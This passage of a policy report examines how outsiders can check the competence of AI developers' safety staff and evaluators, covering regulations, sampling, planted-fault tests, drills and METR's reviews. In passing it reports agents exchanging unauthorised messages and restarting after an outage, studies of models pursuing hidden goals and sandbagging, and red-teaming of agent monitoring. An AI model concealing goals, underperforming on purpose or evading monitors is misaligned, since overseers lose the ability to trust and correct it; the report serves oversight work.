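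A company wouldn't break the law merely by employing an evaluator who meets none of the three criteria, because the criteria appear only in the Code. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act either. But signatories have to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and give them to the AI Office on request, so the office could ask why a company considered its biology team qualified. Meta, which didn't sign, has to show in some other way that its testing satisfies the Act.

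### The dispute over credentials

The wording on qualifications appears to have softened during drafting. The Code's chairs presented a third draft on March 11, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for developers based mainly on that draft, shows roughly what the third draft required. Each team would include people with at least one of three backgrounds: proven expertise in model evaluation, experience designing a published or widely used test, or at least three years of applied work in a relevant field.

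The final Code has much the same list, but it calls the qualifications "indicative". In a new field, it also accepts equivalent experience from study or from work in a neighbouring field. METR's version of the first criterion required expertise in model evaluation, while the final text accepts a doctorate or equivalent experience relevant to the hazard, which makes it easier for a virologist to qualify. METR's template mentions "sufficient time" without giving a number of days. Since METR was paraphrasing, some of these differences may come from its wording.

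*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called for removing the qualifications. It argued that criteria such as a doctorate favour one type of evaluator, although no accepted standard or other evidence shows that such people do better work. It also pointed out that in large companies, researchers may design a test while security engineers or other staff run it. It concluded that any criteria should stay optional until verifiable standards exist.

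The objection about evidence is serious. No study appears to have compared evaluators with and without doctorates, and research on teachers suggests that credentials can be very poor predictors of performance. Some excellent computer security specialists are self-taught and have never published a paper. If companies treated the list as a hiring rule, they might reject these specialists and hire graduates with no experience of breaking into systems.

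However, the list doesn't require a doctorate. A self-taught security specialist with three years' relevant work qualifies under the third criterion, and one with less might qualify through equivalent engineering experience. The Code also applies to the team as a whole, which weakens the point about large companies. Researchers who design a test and engineers who run it can supply different parts of the required expertise.

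The best reply is that without the list, a company would judge the competence of its own evaluators, and outsiders would have little basis for disagreeing. A CV is weak evidence of competence, but an official can check it in an hour and would notice if nobody on a biology team had studied biology. Verifiable standards could also take years to develop, particularly if the companies that help to write them benefit from delay.

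The two sides could agree on a better test. A company that thinks doctorates are irrelevant could test its evaluators with planted answers and show the AI Office the results. The qualifications in the final Code are only indicative, so the Code leaves room for such evidence. If a few companies tested all their evaluators this way, comparing the results of those with and without doctorates would also help settle the dispute.

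### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Companies adopt it voluntarily, and an outside body can certify that they meet it. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

Clause 7.2 requires an organisation to decide what competence people need if their work affects how well it manages AI. The organisation must then make sure they are competent through education, training or experience, fill any gaps, check whether its efforts worked, and keep evidence. An optional list of controls in the standard also covers documenting who builds, tests, operates and maintains an AI system, and what skills they have.

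Clause 7.2 is almost identical to clauses in ISO's standards for quality management and information security. It can therefore apply to a bank that uses a chatbot as well as a company that trains frontier models, but it has no requirements specific to dangerous capabilities. A developer could decide that its biology evaluators need a two-day course, record their attendance, and satisfy much of the clause. An auditor might question that decision, but only one who knew enough about biology evaluations to see that two days is too short.

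The standard could still help with key-person dependency, because a company that documents who can do each task will notice if only one person can run the biology tests. Outsiders can't learn this from the certificate alone, since it doesn't list who can do each task.

### China's rules for data labellers

Chinese rules cover the people who label training data, a group that Western rules mostly leave out. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require companies to write clear labelling rules, train the labellers, and check samples of their work.

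*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, requires companies to train data labellers in the rules and tools, test them, and allow only those who pass to do the work. Companies must retrain and retest labellers regularly, and suspend or withdraw their qualification when necessary. They must also give labellers enough time for each task, and the same person can't both label and review data within one task. The document also requires companies to have enough staff monitoring the service's output for the service's scale. National standards, including one on the security of data labelling, replaced the document in November 2025.

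The labelling requirements are the most like reactor licensing of all these AI rules, because they combine a test with regular retesting. Labelling suits testing because a company can prepare examples with agreed answers and count a labeller's mistakes. Unlike in reactor licensing, however, the employer writes and marks the test, so a company in a hurry could set one that nearly everyone passes.

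The 2024 document also deals mainly with what a chatbot says. Its list of 31 risks includes political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. A labeller could pass the company's test and still not recognise dangerous advice about viruses. The qualification rules don't cover evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities or engineers who can stop a model. Western regulators could still use the method, especially for the contractors who grade models' answers for American developers.

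### US state laws and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover subjects including risk thresholds, safeguards, cyber security, incident response and internal governance. The law doesn't set qualifications or a minimum number for the staff who do this work. A developer could mention its staff under internal governance, but it doesn't have to give any details.

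The law also gives developers a reason to leave such details out. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it promised to keep two qualified virologists and one resigned, it could be in breach until it found a replacement. A promise to use "appropriate expertise" is much less risky. California could reduce this problem by giving companies a fixed period to fill a vacancy, during which they would have to delay any release that depends on the missing skill.

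SB 53 treats safety staff as a distinct group in its whistleblower protections, which cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not retaliate against them for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. An evaluator who believes her team is too small could probably use this protection if she could point to a hazard the team was missing, but a general complaint about workload might not qualify. Infrastructure engineers may be unsure whether they are covered, because their job descriptions are unlikely to mention safety incidents.

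New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but didn't specify what they should know. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, which also has no competence requirements. Illinois has gone further in setting requirements for outside auditors than for developers' own staff.

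The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments that companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. On December 3 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

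Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have many people doing safety work, so they could meet the deadline by relabeling existing staff. The commitment could make more difference at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, but four weeks is very little time to replace the safety team that xAI lost. A team assembled that quickly may consist of engineers from elsewhere in the company who have never evaluated a model for dangerous abilities.

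The companies also have to form their teams before they know what standards will apply. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for the teams. If those standards cover only documents and procedures, a company could satisfy the commitment by giving two engineers a new job title. The standards would do more for safety if they required each company to list its safety-critical tasks, name at least two people who have shown they can do each one, and give somebody on every shift the authority to stop a run.

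## How can an outsider check staff competence?

Suppose a developer states that two employees run its biology tests, that both have doctorates in virology, and that both do the job well. An outsider needs different evidence for each claim. Work records can show that the two employees run the tests, and a university can confirm their doctorates. But someone with a doctorate who runs the tests could still never notice when an answer key marks a correct answer wrong. To check whether the employees do the job well, the outsider has to test them on material with known errors.

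It is much easier to confirm that a team has staff than to find out whether they can do the work, so most public evidence is about whether the staff exist. Even that evidence is limited, since job postings, for example, show whom a company wants to hire rather than who already works there.

### Asking the company

The easiest method is to ask the developers. The survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) asked them to name each team that works mainly on technical safety research, describe its work, and give its approximate number of full-time-equivalent researchers and engineers. Developers had to count each person only once, under that person's main team.

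Four of the nine companies in the index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) didn't respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Of the other five, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a headcount, reporting "10+" people at a Safety Center that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four groups and said there were more, and Meta named two teams. Google DeepMind appears to have left the question blank.

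Companies were hardly more forthcoming in the two earlier editions with the same question, the *AI Safety Index* (2025) of July and the *AI Safety Index* (2025) of December:

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | "Confidential" | 20–30 | 10+ |
| xAI | 4 | No number | Did not respond |
| OpenAI | No number | No number | No number |
| Anthropic | No survey answers | No number | No number |
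| Google DeepMind | No survey answers | Apparently blank | Apparently blank |
| Meta | No survey answers | No survey answers | No number |

Z.ai's safety staff appeared to halve between December and July, probably because the company changed whom it counted. In December it included its post-training team, which shapes a model's behaviour after the main training run, but in July it listed only the Safety Center. The figure "10+" is also only a minimum, so the actual number could be 30.

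xAI gave the most informative answer in any of the three editions. It reported three people who worked on both research and safeguards, and one who worked on product safety. A number that small invites criticism, while a list of team names doesn't, so a company with few safety staff does better to stay vague. The index has an indicator for engaging with the survey, but that did not persuade OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta to give a figure.

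The institute also asked which of five emergency measures each company had in place:

- a tested ability to return to an earlier model within 12 hours
- a tested ability to restrict a model's functions quickly
- a full live drill in the past year
- a written plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
- round-the-clock contacts in government for particular risks.

Z.ai ticked all five items in 2026. A year earlier, it had ticked all but the drill, and xAI had ticked only the two tested abilities. OpenAI described its arrangements in its own words, including response leads, on-call rotations and thresholds for escalating a problem, but did not mention a drill. Anthropic referred to its published policies, and Google DeepMind and Meta appear not to have answered.

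The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. Later that month, OpenAI's on-call staff misjudged the alert that preceded the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's survey answer may still have been accurate, because a company can have a full duty roster even if someone on it misjudges an alert. Z.ai's tick for a drill is no more informative, because it doesn't show what the drill simulated or how the staff performed.

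A company can game a self-report without lying. It can count post-training engineers to inflate the number, or list teams instead of giving a number. The answers also go out of date quickly. OpenAI named Johannes Heidecke as one of its two safety leaders, and his departure became public in the same month as the index. The index may also contain copying errors. In the 2026 edition, one answer about changes to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro appears twice, apparently once under OpenAI's name.

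### Sampling staff files

An outsider who can open personnel files can check qualifications. Say a developer has 40 people on its safety teams and claims that all of them have at least three years of relevant work, one of the criteria in the EU's Code of Practice. The outsider picks ten files at random and calls the previous employers. If six of the 40 people lack the experience, the chance that none of them is in the sample is:

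(34 × 33 × … × 25) / (40 × 39 × … × 31) ≈ 0.15

If six people on a team of 40 lack the relevant experience, an outsider who checks ten staff files at random has about an 85% chance of finding at least one of them. Checking 15 files raises this to 95%. If only one person lacks the experience, checking ten files gives a 25% chance of finding that person, and the outsider would have to check 38 to reach 95%.

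If a random sample of staff files shows no problems, that is good evidence that the company isn't exaggerating its staff's qualifications on a large scale, but it says little about any one person. If the only employee who runs the biology tests is unqualified, an outsider who draws ten files at random will probably miss that employee's file, which is the most important one. It makes more sense to check everyone who does a task alone first, and then sample the rest.

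A reviewer who spends an hour on each file can check all 40 people in a week, so there is little reason to sample. Sampling is more useful for the contractors who label training data. If 5% of 2,000 labellers never passed their required training, a random check of 60 files has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

A company can most easily mislead an outsider by controlling the list of safety staff. It can leave off people whose competence is doubtful, or add a distinguished virologist who advises the team twice a year. To avoid relying on that list, the outsider can pick ten past evaluations or alerts, use system logs to find out who handled them, and ask for those people's files. The company would then have to alter old logs to mislead the outsider. This method also covers infrastructure engineers and others whom the company doesn't think of as safety staff.

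A company can also define "relevant" experience too broadly. Three years of building customer service chatbots might count as AI experience but would be little use for judging a virology answer, so the outsider should write down what counts before seeing any files. Even a perfect file is limited evidence of competence, because equally qualified people can differ widely in skill, as the Michigan surgeons did.

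### Planted faults

An outsider can test whether someone can do the work by giving her work that contains known errors. For example, the outsider gives a reviewer 200 virology answers that she would normally check, with an answer key that is deliberately wrong on 20 of them, and the reviewer finds 17 of the errors.

Her score is 85%, but with only 20 faults, luck could have moved it well above or below the share she would find in the long run. The 95% confidence interval for that share is about 62% to 97%. If the company requires 90%, the result doesn't show whether she meets the standard. If she had found 85 faults out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 76% and 91%.

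A perfect score on a small sample doesn't show that the true rate is close to 100%. If a reviewer finds 20 out of 20, the true rate could still be 83%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. To raise that lower end to 95%, she would have to find 72 out of 72.

The outsider also has to count false alarms, since a reviewer who flags all 200 answers will find every fault. If she flags 17 of the 20 faulty answers and nine of the 180 sound ones, she is telling faulty answers from sound ones well, but if she flags 90 sound answers instead of nine, a colleague will have to redo most of her work.

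These intervals account only for luck. They don't cover the possibility that the planted faults are easier to find than real ones, or that all 20 are versions of the same mistake, which would make the test much shorter in effect. An outsider can make the set more realistic by using errors that other developers have published, or cases in which users got a model to do something the evaluators had said it couldn't do. A second expert who hasn't seen the set should try it first. If she finds only five of the 20, the test may be too hard to separate good reviewers from poor ones.

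The outsider should spread the planted faults over several weeks of ordinary work, including the two weeks before a release, and let the normal rota decide who reviews them. If the company knows the date of the test, it can assign its best reviewer and relieve her of other work. Someone inside the company needs a sealed list of the faults so that no planted answer influences a real decision. That person could tip off the reviewers, so it is better to choose someone from outside their department.

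### Drills

An outsider can use a drill to test whether several teams respond well together, since a planted answer tests only one reviewer. In one useful design, suggested by the Hugging Face breach, the outsider shows one team signs that agents are exchanging messages without permission, and a few weeks later simulates an outage that a different team has to deal with. If the second team fixes the outage and lets the agents restart, as OpenAI's security staff did in July 2026, the warning has not reached the people who needed it. The outsider can also time each step, including the decision to stop the run, which took longest in OpenAI's September incident.

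A company can run only a few full drills a year, which is too few to estimate a team's success rate reliably. A team that passes three out of three could still have a long-run success rate as low as 29%. Failures are more informative, because a single one can show, for example, that nobody on the night shift knew they were allowed to stop a run.

Developers sometimes let outsiders test their safety systems. Employees of METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found new weaknesses. However, the exercise mainly tested the software, not the people who respond to its alerts.

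### Testing what decision-makers understand

Executives who approve a release read a safety case or a summary and decide whether to accept it, so an outsider needs to know whether they understood what they read. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check this in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They point out that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, because nobody could have written it otherwise. Now that people work under heavy time pressure and can have an AI tool draft the document, a safety case can read well without anyone at the company understanding it.

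Under their method, the decision-maker writes a Personal Understanding Statement. Its main claim is that she understands enough to make this particular decision, and she has to support that claim for four "objects" of understanding. The questions in the last column are illustrations of what an outsider might ask someone who is about to approve a model:

| Object | What it covers | Possible question |
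|---|---|---|
| Safety justification | The claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe | Which test result matters most to your conclusion? |
| System in context | The system and the setting in which people will use it | What software and data will the model be able to reach? |
| Decision in frame | What the decision is for, and what follows if it is wrong | If the tests missed something, how would you find out? |
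| Frame selection | Why she faces this decision and not an alternative | Why not release it to a small group first? |

Knowledge can't make up for framing a decision poorly. An executive may know everything about whether a model is safe for the general public and still fail if she never considered limiting the release to trusted users.

For each object, the executive has to show that she can reason from the evidence to the main claims, explain the argument in her own words, predict how it would hold up if something changed, challenge it with plausible objections, and say how she would revise it. To check prediction, an outsider could return to the earlier virology test and ask her what she would do if a virologist found that many of the answers marked wrong were right. An executive who had read only a summary would have to ask someone else, but one who understood the test would say that the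 corrected score might cross the threshold, in which case the model would need stronger safeguards.

Because nobody can understand every part of a safety case, Barrett and colleagues ask the decision-maker to state, for each part, whether she can reconstruct the argument herself or is relying on someone else. If she is relying on someone else, she explains why that person deserves her trust. She also keeps a list of what she doesn't understand and records whether the decision depends on it. If it does, she has to fill the gap, justify relying on an expert, or decline to decide.

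This record would show an outsider which specialists the decision depends on. If an executive relies on one virologist, the outsider can test that virologist with planted answers. The statement also has a place to record unease. A decision-maker who feels that something is wrong has to look for the cause, and if the feeling persists after the search, it becomes a formal objection. OpenAI's testers had no comparable place to record their sense that the GPT-4o update was slightly off.

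Barrett and colleagues suggest several tests to go with the statement. The decision-maker might retell a formal argument as a story, defend the safety case without help from an AI tool, or respond to an AI-written argument that sounds plausible but contains a logical flaw. She might also go through the case with a fixed list of prompts, a technique engineers use to search for hazards in chemical plants.

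So far these are only proposals. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios by working through the roles themselves. In one, a fictional robotics company decides whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people. The other is the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They were able to produce the statements and design the tests, but nobody has taken the tests yet. There is no evidence that people who pass make better decisions, or that the tests distinguish people who understand a safety case from people who only talk well about it.

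A company could have its lawyers write the statement and coach the executive on the likely questions. Follow-up questions she hasn't seen would make coaching less effective. The register poses a harder problem, because someone must judge whether her decision depends on something she doesn't understand, which she may struggle to do. A specialist should at least review those entries.

A proper trial wouldn't be especially difficult. Researchers could give 30 managers the same safety case containing one serious flaw, have them complete the statement and the tests, and see whether those with higher scores were more likely to find the flaw.

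### Talking to staff

An outsider can learn things from staff that aren't in the company's files, such as whether the virologist on the organisation chart has time to run the tests, who ran the last round, and what would happen if that person fell ill. Asking five people separately who ran the last round takes about an afternoon, and five different answers would suggest that responsibility for the company's biology testing is unclear.

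Interviews are better at showing who does the work than how well they do it. Colleagues usually know whom to ask for help, but a whole team can share the same blind spot. Staff may also overpraise friends or unfairly criticize people they dislike. The company can influence the result by choosing whom the outsider meets, rehearsing the answers or having a manager sit in. Even if it does none of these things, staff may hold back because they fear losing their jobs. A written whistleblowing policy doesn't remove that fear. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered Meta's policy reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

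OpenAI fired three safety researchers around October 1, 2026, which gave its remaining staff a new reason to be careful. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR, which was studying the breach from outside. The third, Jasmine Wang, had signed an open letter that summer calling for slower AI development.

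The dismissals followed an inquiry into a leak. According to a Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI was looking for the source of a September 1 news story about the design of its Astra model. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who helped METR study the breach. Greenblatt denies being the source.

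OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a public statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

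The researchers deny sharing confidential information and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

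The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information it believes the researchers mishandled, and the researchers can't easily prove that they shared nothing. METR might be able to describe its side of the conversations, but it declined to comment to NPR.

The three wrote to OpenAI's leadership that dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. Korbak later told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but the effect he describes is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. An employee who sees METR's main contact lose his job, and doesn't know which rule he broke, can't tell which conversation might get her fired too. She will probably tell an auditor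 less, and the auditor won't know what she left out.

The law offers limited protection to an employee who talks to outsiders. California's SB 53 covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so a conversation with METR might not qualify.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors, which seems right whichever side one believes. The rules could name the auditors, the permitted subjects and the approved channel, and bar managers from seeing who said what. OpenAI would benefit too, because it could point to the exact rule an employee had broken. Anthropic has done part of this by telling employees to share information with METR except in listed categories such as model architectures, the Journal reported. An auditor can find out how many alerts someone handled last night without asking about those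 categories.

### Privacy, poaching and secrecy

Developers have some good reasons not to publish who their experts are or how well they perform. Test scores are personal information, and if a team has only one virologist, even an anonymous average for biology could reveal her score. Naming the best evaluators would help competitors recruit them, and developers already hire from one another often. Disclosing that nobody qualified works at weekends would show attackers when the company is most vulnerable. These reasons don't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic won't disclose how many safety researchers they have in total, since a rival or a thief would learn very little from that number.

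A confidential review could deal with much of the problem, because a reviewer can see names, files and scores but publish only conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes the general case for this approach. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them report their evidence and reasoning. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and some model architecture details.

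METR also tells readers how evidence they can't see affects its conclusions. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced a conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR's account of whether the missing material mattered.

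These reviews covered risks from models, but reviewers could use the same arrangement to check staff competence. They could publish a list of safety-critical tasks and state, for each one, whether at least two people had passed a practical test in the past year. The public would learn, for example, that the biology tests depended on one person, without learning her name. If publishing this would create a risk, the reviewers could first give the company two months to train a second person.

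A developer might still prepare two people for test week and then send them back to other work. That would be harder if reviewers were on site for months, because they could see whom staff turn to when something goes wrong.

The arrangement depends on how much the company lets reviewers see and report. METR told the Journal that OpenAI redacted some of the findings from its pilot with METR and Redwood Research. During the Hugging Face inquiry, Korbak had worried that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Checking staff competence should cause less of this conflict, because reviewers can test a virologist without learning how the company builds its models. The reviewers need enough expertise to judge the virologist's answers. They should probably also promise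 not to hire the staff they test, since months spent with a company's best evaluators would leave them well placed to recruit them.

Another approach is to certify individual staff, so that outsiders don't have to examine each company from scratch. ISO/IEC 17024 is an international standard for organisations that certify people. It requires them to base their examinations on an analysis of the job, keep their training separate from their certification decisions, and reassess certificate holders periodically. They can also suspend or withdraw a certificate.

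Industry already uses this approach for work that resembles model evaluation. Inspectors who look for hidden cracks in pipelines and aircraft parts can qualify under a related standard, ISO 9712. In the practical examination, candidates inspect samples whose flaws the examiners have already mapped, as in a planted-fault test. Holders must renew their certificates after five years.

If evaluators had such a certificate, a developer could state that four of its five biology testers held one, and the certifier could confirm the number without publishing names. The test would be the same at every company, so a developer in a hurry couldn't set an easier one. However, a certificate would make evaluators easier to poach, since a competitor could recognise a good one without seeing her work. The examiners also couldn't use a company's confidential tests or tools, so they would measure general skill,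 and the developer would still have to check that an evaluator could run the company's own tests.

There may also be too few people to certify. If only 50 people worldwide evaluated frontier models for biological hazards, most candidates would know the examiners, many would have worked with them, and nobody could base the pass mark on experience. Certification, like licensing, would suit incident responders and data labellers better than these specialists. Checking a company's only virologist with 20 planted answers and a confidential reviewer would be quicker than certification and would reveal more.

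## Do the outside checkers have enough expertise themselves?

An outside checker has to know enough virology to mark a virologist's test, and enough about handling runaway agents to judge how well a team responded to one. Few people outside the developers have this knowledge, and most of them work for a handful of small organisations.

### Who could do the checking

METR, a non-profit, tests what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, specialises in models that deceive their overseers, and SecureBio in biological threats. Commercial firms are entering the field too. Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on evaluations and adversarial testing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

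Governments have their own specialists. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers, while the EU AI Office has the legal power to demand access to them.

The figures for METR below come from its *Updates* page and an unsigned article, *AI Safety Sector Faces Severe Talent Shortage Despite $500,000 Salaries*. The figures for the public bodies are older and come from government websites, budgets and job advertisements.

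| Organisation | Staff | Funding | Pay for specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 35 (August 2026) | About $71 million in commitments over six months (2026) | Up to $503,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff (2025) | £66 million (2025–26) | Up to about £145,000 |
| CAISI | No figure | Up to $10 million (2024, under its earlier name) | Mostly under $200,000 |
| EU AI Office | Over 125, including lawyers and policy staff (2025) | No figure | EU civil service grades |

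Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and was spending nearly $1.3 million a year on each, mostly in shares. METR's highest salary is about 40% of that average, and the UK institute's is about 15%. The average is inflated by the rapid rise in the value of Anthropic's shares, but a researcher choosing between job offers will still notice the difference.

The unsigned article reports that METR has struggled to recruit enough qualified researchers. METR doesn't seem to be short of money, since its new funding commitments would pay 140 people its top salary for a year, before other costs. Six of its staff now work inside Anthropic. Placing six people at each of the four companies covered by its early 2026 risk report would take 24, and METR names 25 technical staff on its website.

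An outside checker doesn't need as many people as the company it checks. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, finishing in March 2026, and found several new weaknesses. One skilled person was enough because the target was narrow and it was clear whether each attack had worked.

A broad review takes more people. *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, in Global Security Mag, quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as arguing that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement with bank supervision, and Krell replied that large banks get teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures refined over decades. He expected METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell works for a company that sells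 security services, but his point about the number of reviewers is hard to dispute. He also welcomed the access itself and asked people to treat the results as those of a pilot.

The checkers' skills are also uneven, and none of them could credibly judge all the safety-critical teams at a developer. METR is strongest on AI agents, so it is well placed to judge the people who monitor them, but it would need help to mark a virology test. SecureBio could mark the test but might know little about an emergency stop. A commercial auditor can check infrastructure engineers and release managers by sampling records and tracing who approved a change, but may not know which changes are dangerous. The UK institute has the widest range of these, with separate teams for chemical and biological risks, cyber attacks and safeguards.

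### What METR could and could not judge

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to the danger that its models might act against the company's intentions. The section bases its argument on eight claims and includes a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, evaluates the assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight.

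The outside reviewers could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but they attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to the company's safeguards or alignment training. Checking only that the report was complete would have missed this distinction, which matters for the next model because an argument based on limited abilities gets weaker with every release.

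Jurkovic and colleagues needed unpublished material for some of their judgements. The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled reader with only the public report would probably have judged the monitoring too favourably.

They could not determine whether the models had hidden bad tendencies. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the assessment would have detected a higher risk. They also could not tell from one document who had run the tests or whether those people were good at it.

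Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes to wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments, and says its conclusions did not change during the company's check. The reviewers may still have written more cautiously because they knew a veto was possible.

Two weeks later METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much deeper access. Anthropic had shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. Its review of the February edition of the same section, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was harsher, concluding that the report did not adequately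 support its claim of very low risk.

Access to confidential evidence did not remove the reviewers' uncertainty in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They explain that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. Neither group had a reliable method for doing so, and hiring better reviewers would not have solved this. Anthropic's redactions, made to avoid helping competitors, also prevent other experts from checking METR's interpretation against their own.

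### Testing the testers

Researchers have occasionally measured how well auditors find planted problems. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did so in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), an experiment led by Anthropic. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and four other teams tried to discover it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. Because only one team had such limited access, its failure could reflect the team rather than the access, but it suggests that even skilled auditors need to do more than question the model.

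The UK AI Security Institute ran a similar exercise for *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means doing badly on a test on purpose. One team hid abilities in some of the models, and another could not reliably identify which ones. A little extra training often restored a model's hidden ability, but it could also improve models that were not sandbagging, which produced false alarms. Specialists at one of the best-staffed public bodies in the field had this difficulty, so a clean report from any evaluator should not be treated as proof.

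Working conditions are worse outside the laboratory. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) found that some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks before a release. They often share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage. Realistic tests are also expensive. Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp said that a hard cyber security test would require unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. With so little time and limited access to the model, an expert may do no better than a novice who has several weeks.

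### What the rules ask of checkers

Appendix 3.5 of the EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign the Code to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to running their own tests. The outsiders must have significant expertise in the risk they are testing for, and skill and experience in model evaluation. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect confidential information.

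Security is difficult for a small organisation. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Governments and criminals have more reason to attack an evaluator once it has office space and internal access at a developer.

A company doesn't need an outside evaluator if its new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the AI Office how it met the condition for the exemption.

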